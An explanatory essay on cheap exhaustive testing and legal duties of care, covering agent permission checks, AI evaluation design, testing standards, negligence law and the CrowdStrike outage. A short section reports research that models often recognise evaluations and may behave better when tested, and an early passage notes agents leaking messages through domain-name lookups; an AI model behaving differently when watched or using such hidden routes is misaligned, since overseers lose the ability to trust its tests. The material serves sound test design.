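Suppose an agent has 20 tools and might use any of them to read, change or delete the contents of 500 folders. A script can attempt all 30,000 actions from the agent's account, on a copy of the system, and compare the results with a written list of what the agent should be able to do. The same approach works for network connections. A computer has 65,535 usable TCP ports, the numbered channels through which it accepts connections, so 100 computers have about 6.6 million. At 10,000 attempts a second, a script can try them all in 11 minutes. These checks don't need an AI judge, and repeating them normally gives the same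 result.

The list of routes has to include those that people forget. An agent without web access may still be able to look up domain names, and those lookups can carry messages out. It may also be able to use a permitted service, such as a software download server, to fetch something. Testers can draw accounts, machines and services as points, add an arrow wherever one can use another, and have a program follow the arrows from the agent. With 1,000 points there are fewer than a million arrows, and a program needs about a second to find everything the agent can reach.

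The result holds only while the permissions stay the same. In 1976 Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman proved that if users can keep creating new accounts and files and passing on rights to them, no algorithm can determine in general whether someone will eventually gain a particular right. Developers can avoid this problem by not letting the agent change permissions and by repeating the check whenever someone else changes them.

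Some tools accept any text, such as one that runs whatever command the agent writes. A tester can't try every command, but can check which files and connections the account running them can access. Those permissions limit the damage a bad command can do, but they don't prevent the agent from misusing access it needs for its work.

### Differences between the test and real use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked them to tell which came from evaluations and which from real use. In a pair with one example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for a human baseline.

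Bias audits are especially easy to recognise if a prompt shows two identical applicants with different names. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* avoids this by varying the applicants' qualifications as well as their names, so that no single prompt looks like an audit. Each racial group appears equally often at each quality level and in each position, so researchers can still isolate the effect of the names by comparing many prompts. Another set of prompts compares made-up groups whose names come from the same demographic group, to measure how often the method finds a difference where there is none.

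Test prompts can also be too simple. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites a finding by Karvonen and Marks that instructions against bias reduced disparities in simple hiring prompts but stopped working once the prompts contained realistic detail.

A model can treat a test differently from real use only if something in its input differs. An exhaustive test of a fixed form can remove any such difference. If the office tests exactly the same 64,000 prompts that it will send for applicants, including every hidden instruction, nothing in the input distinguishes the test from real use. This no longer holds if a special account name for the test appears in the input, or if the model has memory of earlier conversations.

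Agents are harder to test because their history becomes part of the input, which multiplies the number of cases at every step. A test of single answers covers only the first step. *AgentFairBench* therefore tests each decision inside an agent loop, at several levels of complexity, and also measures the agent's requests for more information. For example, an agent could give two applicants the same decision but ask one of them for more documents.

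Developers can keep the domain small by limiting what the agent remembers. Suppose that after each step it keeps only four yes/no notes and erases everything else. With 1,000 possible results per step, there are 16 × 1,000 = 16,000 combinations to test. If the agent is deterministic, testing them all is enough for any number of steps, as with the door lock and its stored count. If it is not deterministic, a failure rate of 0.1 percent per step gives an almost 10 percent chance of at least one failure in 100 steps.

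Such an agent would be much less capable than one that remembers everything, so this design suits routine tasks best.

### How evaluators choose their cases

Evaluators of language models usually test a sample of inputs. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash writes ten inputs for each behaviour under study, and the researchers collect ten responses to each input. This is a reasonable way to compare how often differently trained models show a behaviour, but it would be weak evidence that a model never shows it. Even if none of the ten responses to an input showed the behaviour, the model could still show it on up to 26 percent of runs with that input, at 95 percent confidence, and its responses to other inputs would remain untested.

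Other evaluators fill templates with sampled values. *CombEval* (2026) uses this method to write counting problems, since there are far too many possible problems to list. *LatentMD* (2026) tests how models format text that contains program code. For each of 12 languages and formats, it draws 15 tasks from an existing collection, five at each of three difficulty levels. A fixed random seed gives every model the same 4,179 prompts, which makes comparisons fair, but a model could still fail on a task that the sample left out.

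*AgentFairBench* reports that Hartmann and colleagues developed a sampling method that needs up to 40 times fewer queries than stratified sampling to reach a chosen level of error. Such methods are useful when each query is expensive or the input domain is enormous. When a form has 64,000 versions and one pass through them costs $32, there is much less reason to reduce the number of queries, particularly if one wrong answer could cost someone a benefit.

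### Standards for testing AI

International standards for testing AI leave the choice of technique to testers. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a technical report from 2020, offers guidelines on testing AI-based systems. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, first published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025), contains requirements as well as guidance. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series to AI. Under it, testers identify suitable techniques based on a system's risks. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), from the certification company SGS, describes it as the first milestone in a new series, covering test levels, processes and documentation.

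The document builds on the 29119 series, so testers can use that series' "all combinations testing". For the benefit form, this means testing all 64,000 prompts. Under a risk-based approach, they would do this because a wrong decision does harm, not just because there are few prompts.

Aviation has no finished standard for machine learning yet. In 2019 the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee, which is now writing one, called ED-324 or ARP6983. According to the committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

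The first edition will cover only models that engineers train in advance on labelled examples and that don't change in use. It will also exclude software at levels A and B, whose failure would do the most harm. The committee warned in the August 2025 slides that the details might still change.

Code coverage doesn't help much with these models. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent structural coverage. Regulators therefore look at input coverage. The FAA expects developers' data to cover the domain of valid input values, which it calls "data completeness". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence that tests leave no safety gaps in the conditions where a system will operate, and suggests dividing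 those conditions into small boxes to examine the density of the data and the stability of the model.

Dividing each of five inputs into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes. Testing one input in each box covers every box but not every input, so engineers still have to assume that the network behaves similarly throughout each box. Jia and Rinard's networks don't need this assumption because they round all the inputs in a box to a single input. These networks come close to the small, isolated software for which DO-178C already accepts exhaustive input testing, though a developer would have to persuade the authority that the rounded system is safe to fly.

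## When leaving out a cheap check is a failure of care

Neither DO-178C nor the new documents on testing AI require developers to try every input, even when a computer could test them all in minutes. A developer can therefore meet every applicable standard and still be careless, because the duty to take reasonable precautions doesn't depend on whether a standard mentions them. Whether skipping a check breaches that duty depends on what the developer could have known beforehand and how much time and money the check would have taken.

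### The premises and their evidence

The argument that someone was careless to leave out a check has five premises:

1. The developer could foresee that a fault of this kind might harm someone.
2. A check was available at the time.
3. The check would probably have revealed the fault while there was still time to act.
4. The check cost little compared with the expected loss it could prevent.
5. Nothing excused leaving it out.
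6. Therefore leaving it out was careless.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | The Zune's date routine |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | Earlier failures of the same kind, or warnings from staff | Programmers knew that leap years cause mistakes |
| Available check | A method, an oracle and equipment that existed before release | Any reliable calendar program could supply the dates |
| Likely to reveal the fault | A run of the omitted check on the faulty version | The test fails on day 366 |
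| Low cost | Hours of work, machine time and delay, set against the likely loss | Some hours of work, for a product with a million users |
| No excuse | The reasons that people recorded at the time | Microsoft might say that it relied on the driver's supplier |

A frozen music player does little harm to each owner, but if a million owners would each pay a dollar to avoid losing a day's use, the total loss is $1 million. If one date routine in a hundred contains such a fault, the expected loss is $10,000, while an afternoon's testing costs a few hundred dollars. On these figures, skipping the test was careless, though much less serious than skipping it for a medical device.

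Hindsight can make a fault seem more foreseeable than it was. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24 percent of those who decided in advance thought the risk justified the precaution, but 57 percent of those who learned that a flood had followed judged the city negligent for omitting it. Hindsight may likewise influence someone who says that the Zune's makers should have tested 31 December 2008, because before the launch that date was one among thousands. The advice to test every date doesn't depend on hindsight, since a tester can follow it without knowing where the fault is.

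### Clifford's shipowner

*The Ethics of Belief*, an 1877 essay by the mathematician W. K. Clifford, begins with a parable, reprinted in The Marginalian (2017), about a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea. He knows the ship is old and poorly built and has often needed repairs. He considers a thorough and expensive overhaul, but talks himself out of his doubts and comes to believe sincerely that the ship is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance money.

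Clifford held that the shipowner was guilty of the passengers' deaths because his evidence gave him no right to his belief, and that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford concluded that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. One of his arguments, as the University of Colorado's *W. K. Clifford's "The Ethics of Belief"* summarises it, is that beliefs held without enough investigation may harm other people.

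Even if the shipowner's only mistake was to send the ship, not to believe it was safe, Clifford argued that he still had a duty to investigate, because a person who can't change his beliefs can choose what to do about them. A developer who sincerely believes that a routine works has the same duty. The philosopher William James objected in 1896 that people must sometimes decide before the evidence can settle a question, but his objection has little force when the developer can get the evidence in an afternoon.

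Clifford's view also avoids the problem of hindsight, because the verdict doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. But he gave no measure of how much evidence is enough. Nobody can inspect every plank before every voyage, and a developer needs to know when a further check is worth doing.

### What a check is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, if certain conditions hold. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good's result follows from a short inequality:

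max over a of Σ P(e)·U(a, e) ≤ Σ P(e)·(max over a of U(a, e))

Here, a is an action, e is a possible result of the check, P(e) is the probability of that result, and U(a, e) is the expected utility of the action given the result. On the left, a person chooses one action for all results. On the right, they see the result first and choose the best action for it. They could still choose the same action every time, so looking first can't leave them worse off on average. The two sides are equal if no result would change the decision. So a firm that would release its product whatever the test showed gains nothing by testing.

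Suppose a product has a 1 percent chance of containing a fault that would cost $10 million. Releasing it unchecked has an expected loss of $100,000. A check that catches the fault 95 percent of the time reduces this to $5,000, so the check is worth $95,000. If repairing the fault costs $200,000, the firm has a 0.95 percent chance of finding the fault and paying for the repair. That averages $1,900 and lowers the check's value to $93,100. Investigating false alarms lowers it further.

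Developers rarely know the chance of a fault precisely, but they often don't need to. If the check costs $2,000 and repairs cost little, the check pays for itself unless the chance of a fault is below about one in 4,750. People who disagree about whether the chance is 1 percent or 0.1 percent can still agree that the firm should run the check.

Good's theorem assumes that checking uses no resources and doesn't change the available actions or their outcomes. This assumption fails if a test delays a launch or wears out the device. It also fails if a firm's own report of a fault becomes evidence against it in a lawsuit. A firm that counts only its own losses may then prefer not to know about the fault. The shipowner had a similar motive, because he was insured and the emigrants bore the risk. A calculation meant to show whether someone took enough care has to include other people's losses.

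The theorem also assumes that people will draw the right conclusion from the result. A passed check can do harm if they trust it too much. Suppose the firm in the example would normally release its product in stages, which would limit the damage from a fault to $1 million and the expected loss to $10,000. If a check that catches only 80 percent of faults persuades the firm to release the product everywhere at once, the expected loss doubles to $20,000, because there is still a 0.2 percent chance of losing $10 million. A firm that calculated the remaining risk correctly would have kept the staged release unless staging cost more than the $18,000 it would save in expected losses.

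A manager who hears that the software has passed on every input may wrongly assume that the test also covered interactions between software and people, and mistakes in the requirements. Ashmore leaves both out of his analysis of testing.

### When there are thousands of cheap checks

Developers could run thousands of checks on any large product, and the total cost may be high even if each check is cheap. Five thousand checks at $200 each cost $1 million. That many checks may also cause too many false alarms. If each check gives a false alarm on one release in a thousand, developers will see an average of five per release, and they may start to ignore all alarms.

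A firm should judge each check by the loss it can still prevent once the others are in place. In the example with the $10 million fault, a second check that independently catches 95 percent of what the first one missed is worth $4,750, and a third is worth about $240. If each check costs $2,000, the firm should run only the first two. If the second check misses the same faults as the first, it is worth nothing. A developer who left out the third check was not careless, even if that check would have caught the fault that later did the damage.

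If all 5,000 checks are still worth more than they cost when judged this way, the $1 million total is worth spending. A firm that can't afford them may have to sell a simpler product. More often, most of the checks on such a list overlap or concern trivial faults.

Trying every input to one component counts here as one check, because the tester writes one loop and one comparison whether the loop covers 100 dates or 18,628. Adding inputs takes more machine time but almost no extra work for the tester, so a long list of inputs is a poor reason to leave most of them out.

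### The Hand formula

American courts have compared the burden of a precaution with the expected loss since at least the 1940s. The best-known case concerns the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour that was moored at a Manhattan pier in January 1944. Its attendant had gone ashore the evening before the accident. A tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted the mooring lines badly, and the *Anna C* drifted away with five other barges and struck a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and it sank.

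In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss. He wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

B < P × L

Hand concluded that an attendant should have been aboard during daylight working hours, because crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

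Hand didn't put numbers on any of the three quantities. He wrote that there was no general rule about attendants, and he left open whether one had to be aboard at night. He also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", so the burden of a precaution can include inconvenience and loss of freedom as well as money.

The formula needs a small correction for software checks. The burden should be compared with the loss that the check prevents, which can be less than P × L, the whole expected loss. In the example, P × L is $100,000, but a check that misses 5 percent of faults prevents only $95,000 of that loss. For an exhaustive test with a correct oracle, the two amounts are the same, apart from the cost of repairs.

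### Radio sets and industry custom

Developers who leave out an exhaustive test can usually say that others in their industry do too. Hand had dealt with a similar argument 15 years earlier. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T. J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. The weather bureau broadcast forecasts twice a day, but the tugs' owner hadn't supplied radio receivers, and the crews' own sets were out of order.

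In the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found that a reliable radio receiver cost little and could warn a tug of dangers its master had no other way to discover. He answered the argument that most tugs didn't carry one by saying that a whole industry may be slow to adopt new devices. Courts decide what prudence requires, he wrote, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

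The case didn't depend on this famous sentence, because Hand also found no settled custom. Some tugs had receivers and others didn't. A developer whose competitors all leave out a certain test could therefore argue that the sentence is only a general remark. Later courts have relied on it anyway. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not giving a patient in her thirties a pressure test for glaucoma, even though their profession didn't routinely test people under 40.

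The principle in *Helling* could require doctors to spend a lot to find each case, even when the test itself is cheap. The court accepted that glaucoma affects only about one in 25,000 people in that age group. If each test cost $4, doctors would spend about $100,000 to find one patient, and they would also have to examine everyone with a false alarm. Software developers have an advantage because one test of a component covers every copy they sell.

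The tug case is also a good model for proving that a check would have made a difference. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater after the morning forecast. The evening forecast, which a working receiver would have picked up, was worse, and the master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have taken shelter too if he had heard it. The other masters' decisions were valuable evidence because they had made them before the storm, without hindsight.

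The barges' owner had also left out a check. It claimed to have taken proper care of the barges, but the pumps on both failed in the gale. Hand called the pump inspections "perfunctory" and wrote that sufficient inspections would have prevented the loss. A developer who runs a few easy tests just to have some testing on record is in a similar position.

### As far as reasonably practicable

British safety law sets a stricter test. Employers and others who create risks often have to reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained this phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble that a precaution would take. The owner may leave out the precaution only if it proves that the sacrifice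 is grossly disproportionate to the risk. It must make this comparison before any accident happens, which guards against hindsight.

Hand's formula does not require a check worth $95,000 if it costs more than that, but the British test still requires it if it costs only slightly more. The court set no exact ratio, but if "gross disproportion" meant a factor of three, the limit would be $285,000. The British test also puts the burden of proof on whoever left out the precaution.

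Engineers call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable". Ashmore argues that following a software standard may not be enough to meet it. Standards have to suit many kinds of software, so they are unlikely to require methods that work only for some, such as exhaustive testing or measuring reliability with millions of tests. If one of these methods is possible for a particular component, a developer who only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk, so the risk may not be as low as reasonably practicable.

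Ashmore is an engineer, and his paper carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the views of the Ministry of Defence, so this is an argument and not a rule of law. But it fits Asquith's test well. Testing all 134 million inputs in Ashmore's example takes about 116 hours on one processor core, which costs about $6 at five cents an hour. If the software could injure someone, $6 is clearly not grossly disproportionate to the risk.

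Most of the work is in writing the oracle, which determines whether each output is correct. If the developer already has a specification that a computer can run, as Ashmore's team did, the test takes little extra work. If engineers would have to spend six months writing one, the developer may have a better use for their time, such as a careful review of the code.

### Defects that nobody could have discovered

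*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, including software, whether or not the manufacturers were at fault. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive continues to cover earlier ones. The first version covered products sold after 9 December and left those sold before 9 December to the old directive, so neither applied to a product first sold on that day. Checking the boundary date would have revealed the gap, which a correction closed in May 2026 by changing "after 9 December" to "after 8 December".

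The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that a check would have found the defect. What a test could have found matters only if the manufacturer uses the *development risk defence*. Under this defence, the manufacturer escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge".

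The old directive contained almost the same defence, which the European Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The Court held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge at the time, not the usual practice in the manufacturer's industry or what the manufacturer happened to know. That knowledge must also have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the Court, gave the example of research that a scholar in Manchuria publishes only in a local Chinese journal, which a European manufacturer could not be expected to find. The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) repeats the reference to the most advanced accessible knowledge.

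In a simple case, the defence should therefore fail if an exhaustive test was feasible. Suppose a pump gives a patient ten times the right dose at one of its 50,000 possible settings. Trying every setting is a method from introductory textbooks, so it is plainly accessible. If the right doses were known and a computer could have run the test in a minute, the manufacturer can hardly prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. Showing that other manufacturers test only a sample doesn't help.

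The defence could still succeed if the test could not have revealed the problem. Suppose every setting on the pump gives the dose that the best medical research recommended, and doctors later learn that this dose is harmful. The pump would have passed an exhaustive test, because the expected doses it was checked against contained the same mistake. The manufacturer might then show that no accessible knowledge could have revealed the danger.

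It is less clear what happens if a test is possible but would take a very long time. A thousand fast cores would take 214 days to try every 64-bit input. The defence refers to knowledge, not to the time or money a test requires, which suggests that a manufacturer can't rely on either. But a court might hesitate to say that anyone "could" discover a defect if the search would take a million years. The answer may also change after the sale. The new directive refers to the whole period in which a product is under the manufacturer's control, including any time when the manufacturer can still supply software updates. A test that was too slow when the product went on sale may become feasible during that period, as happened with Dijkstra's multiplier over a few decades.

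An English High Court judgment under the old directive suggests that the defence may fail even when no test is possible. In *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001), the claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Mr Justice Burton ruled that producers cannot use the defence once they know, or should know, that a product of this type may have the defect. It made no difference that nobody could detect the virus in an individual bag of blood, as CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains.

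Everyone knows that software may contain faults. If EU courts applied Burton's reasoning at that level of generality, software manufacturers could almost never use the defence, and it would hardly matter whether an exhaustive test was feasible. The courts may instead ask whether the particular kind of fault was known. Burton is an English judgment and doesn't bind them, and no court has yet applied the new directive. The article *development risks defence in the digital age* examines the 2022 proposal for the directive and questions whether producers of AI products should be able to use the defence, since it could leave people injured by those products without compensation. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of products if this serves the public interest and is proportionate.

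An exhaustive test is useful in court mainly as evidence, and it doesn't protect a manufacturer whose product turns out to be defective. When a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents, including test records. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

### Testing duties under the EU AI Act

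The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" systems to test them before putting them on the market, rather than to compensate people afterwards. The tests must use measures and probabilistic thresholds that the providers have set beforehand. Systems that help public authorities decide who qualifies for benefits count as high-risk, so the duty would apply to the benefit form with 64,000 possible prompts.

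The Act doesn't require exhaustive tests, and a probabilistic threshold can permit known mistakes. If the provider sets the threshold at 99.5 percent, the system could pass with 320 wrong decisions among the 64,000. The Act also requires providers to reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible. Leaving 320 known mistakes in place would be hard to defend under that rule, particularly when a short program could correct them.

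These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. Since August 2025, the providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty to evaluate those models, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

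A breach of the AI Act can make it easier to claim compensation, because it can lead a court to presume that a product is defective, as Bonneville notes in *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*. Claimants can't use the high-risk testing duties in this way until those duties apply, almost a year after the new liability rules take effect. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability. IADC's *EU Updates on Liability for AI and Software* reports that the Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims that someone was careless in testing an AI system therefore depend mainly on national law.

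### Losses that nobody has to pay for

Someone who carelessly leaves out a check may still not be liable for the resulting loss. Courts in many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, meaning losses that don't result from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), workmen cut a power cable to a steel factory. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on the metal it would have melted during the outage. Faulty software often causes only purely financial losses.

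The new directive has similar limits. A claimant can recover for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not for damage to the defective product itself or for purely financial loss. The owner of a frozen Zune would get nothing under it, and neither would a person who lost a benefit because of a faulty form, even if the developer could have found the mistake for $32.

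Businesses can also limit liability by contract. Pinsent Masons describes a dispute in which Sanderson sold business software to Watford on terms that excluded liability for indirect losses and capped other liability at the contract price. Watford, which had a monthly turnover of £1.5 million, pointed out that a problem could do it considerable harm, but Sanderson refused to change the terms. In 2001 the English Court of Appeal upheld them as reasonable between two experienced businesses.

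Such a contract can be fair. The customer may pay a lower price in return for taking on the risk, and can run its own tests. But a limit on liability weakens the supplier's reason to test. If the limit is $500,000, the check in the example prevents $95,000 of expected loss but saves the supplier only $4,750. A supplier that counts only its own losses would refuse to spend $20,000 on it.

None of this makes leaving out the check less careless. Rules on financial loss exist partly to keep courts from facing too many claims. A contract determines how two parties share a loss, but people who never signed it haven't agreed to bear the risk. The directive reflects this by letting businesses divide the cost among themselves but not exclude liability to the injured person.

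### Checks that settle the question

A check that settles a question outright reduces expected loss only slightly more than one that nearly settles it. In the example, a test that always catches the fault is worth $100,000, while one that catches it 95 percent of the time is worth $95,000. The size of the possible loss matters far more. If the fault would cost $1,000, the test that always catches it would be worth only $10.

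A check that only reduces a risk can still be a duty, especially when no better check exists. Before laboratories had a test for hepatitis C, they could use "surrogate screening", which looked for other signs in a donor's blood that infection was more likely. The Infected Blood Inquiry records Burton's view that a measure that would prevent or reduce a risk should be taken unless its disadvantages outweigh its advantages. Surrogate screening would have missed some infected blood, but on his view that was not a sufficient reason to leave it out.

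A conclusive check does create a stronger duty in other respects, because it is easier to prove that omitting it let a fault through. Suppose the Zune's makers had tested no dates at all, and an owner claims that they should have tested 500 at random. Those tests would have had only a 30 percent chance of including one of the 13 bad days, so the makers could reply that they would probably have missed the fault anyway. They could not say this if the owner claimed that they should have tested all 18,628 days, because that test was certain to find the fault.

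Careful engineers may disagree about whether to run 500 random tests or 5,000, because another test always adds a little more evidence. But when testing every possible input takes less than a second, they can't reasonably disagree about whether to include the last few thousand.

Testing a sample of settings can support the claim that failures are rare, but not that a device works at every setting. By Clifford's standard, a developer who could check every setting in a minute but doesn't has no right to believe that they all work, and even less right to assure a patient that they do.

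## Cases in which a cheap check was not made

When software fails badly, the accounts of what the developer left out mostly come from people with something at stake. An injured party makes an *allegation*, which may be false. The company may make an *admission* about its own conduct, but can word it to limit its liability. A court or regulator may make a *finding*, though a company that settles has usually not challenged the finding at trial. The cases below include all three.

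### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, crashed more than eight million Windows computers. According to Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026), the outage disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency lines, and CrowdStrike's share price fell 32 percent over the next 11 days.

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, includes a *sensor*, a program that monitors a customer's computer for signs of an attack. CrowdStrike changes the sensor's code only when it releases a new version, but it also sends out small files of detection rules between versions. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that engineers define a template with a fixed number of fields, and each rule sets one condition per field. A condition can be a specific pattern or a *wildcard*, which accepts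 anything. When a relevant event occurs on the computer, the sensor collects a value for each field and compares it with the rule's condition.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The template defined 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. This did no harm while every rule had a wildcard in field 21, because the sensor did not inspect the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which had a specific condition in field 21. The sensor tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed. Because part of the sensor runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too.

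CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) describes a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21, while the longer report says that 21 fields were expected and 20 were supplied. The two accounts agree because the sensor's code used 20 fields, while the template defined 21.

The template had passed every test. CrowdStrike's engineers had picked 12 automated test cases to represent normal use, and all 12 had a wildcard in field 21. A separate stress test used a rule that matched any value. Several earlier sets of rules, also with wildcards in field 21, had worked on customers' computers. None of these rules required a specific value in field 21, so the tests could have kept passing for years. A validation program did examine the new rules before their release, but it compared them with the definition, which specified that 21 values would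 be available.

At least three checks could have exposed the fault before the release, and a fourth precaution could have limited the damage.

| Precaution | What it covers | Effect on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of fields in each definition with the number of values in the code | Every template | Finds the mismatch, months earlier |
| Test each field with a specific condition | Every field, but not every possible condition | Fails on field 21, months earlier |
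| Load the finished update on one computer | A single trial | Very probably crashes that computer |
| Send the update to a small group of customers first | A small share of real computers | Crashes fewer computers |

A program can compare the two numbers for every template each time engineers build the sensor, so the check is exhaustive. It takes a few lines of code. CrowdStrike wrote it on the day of the outage, put it into use eight days later, and confirmed that no other template had the same problem.

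The CrowdStrike template involved in the failure had 21 fields, each of which could hold a wildcard or a specific condition. That gives 2^21, or about 2.1 million, combinations, but the failure depended on only one field, so 21 tests, each with a specific condition in a different field, would have been enough to find it. CrowdStrike now requires such a test for every field of every template. These tests don't cover most of the patterns an engineer could write in a field, because the number of possible patterns is unlimited.

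The simplest check would have been to load the file on one computer. The sensor evaluated the new rules the next time Windows reported a message between programs, so a test computer would probably have crashed soon after loading the file. Reading past the end of a list doesn't always cause a crash, because the memory there may be readable, so a careful tester would have used several computers.

Speed matters for these updates because customers remain exposed to a new kind of attack until the rules arrive. Suppose a trial on one computer costs $100, including the harm from a few minutes' delay. If a bad update causes a loss of $500 million, the trial is worth running if it catches at least one such update in every five million.

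CrowdStrike lists the lack of a specific test for field 21 as one of the causes, along with the mismatch itself and the lack of a safeguard to keep the sensor from reading past the end of the list. The company thereby admits a gap in its tests but not negligence, which also depends on what it could have foreseen and what excuses it had.

### Delta's lawsuit

Delta Air Lines suffered more than any other American airline. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers. Delta said the outage cost it $550 million in lost revenue and extra expenses, but saved it $50 million on fuel. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. CrowdStrike and Microsoft have blamed Delta's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of their help, so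 the parties also dispute how much of the loss the update caused.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed Delta to pursue a claim against CrowdStrike for gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence. In a passage quoted in AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*, she noted Delta's allegation that the error would have been discovered "if CrowdStrike had tested the July update on one computer". She added that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

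Ellerbe did not find that CrowdStrike had been negligent, or that a test on one computer would have caught the error. She was ruling on CrowdStrike's motion to dismiss the case before either side presented its evidence. At that stage a judge assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Ellerbe called the standards for such a motion "indulgent". According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, a Georgia court can't dismiss a complaint unless it is certain that no claim is possible.

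CrowdStrike's account of the crash makes Delta's allegation plausible, but Delta still has to prove it. The ruling suggests that a claimant can base a case on the omission of a very modest check, since Delta did not have to allege that CrowdStrike should have tested every field or every possible rule. The less work an omitted check would have taken, the harder it is to explain why nobody did it, and for gross negligence that matters more than how thorough the check would have been.

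Ellerbe also let Delta pursue a claim of computer trespass, because the airline says it had opted out of automatic updates. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* lists the fraud claim among those she dismissed, though the finding it quotes on fraudulent inducement concerns only statements made before 30 June 2022, when the companies signed their contract. Delta had already withdrawn its claims under product liability law and Georgia's Fair Business Practices Act. Reuters reports that the ruling let Delta pursue most of its case, while Transportation Today reports that the judge dismissed most of it. The reports differ partly because a judge can let a claim proceed while ruling out most of the money at stake.

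The contract limits each company's liability and excludes indirect and consequential damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any award to stay in the "single-digit-millions of dollars". A limit of $5 million, for instance, would cover 1 percent of what Delta says it lost. Delta argued that Georgia's *economic loss rule* did not apply. The rule generally stops a party from using a negligence claim to recover losses that belong under a contract. Ellerbe was not persuaded, and wrote that two successful and sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid the rule. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage* reports CrowdStrike's explanation that the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a "confidential relationship", one of special trust that can create duties beyond the contract. No court has yet decided how much Delta could recover.

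CrowdStrike states in its quarterly report for the period to 30 April 2026 that discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides, is under way. Test records and engineers' messages could show whether anyone considered running the update on a computer first and, if so, why they decided against it.

Other lawsuits over the outage ended without a decision about the tests. Shareholders cited former employees in alleging that CrowdStrike had no test plans and no quality assurance team. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed their case in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown that the company intended to defraud investors. His ruling doesn't contradict the former employees, since a company can test badly without deceiving anyone. The shareholders did not appeal, and the judgment is final, according to CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*.

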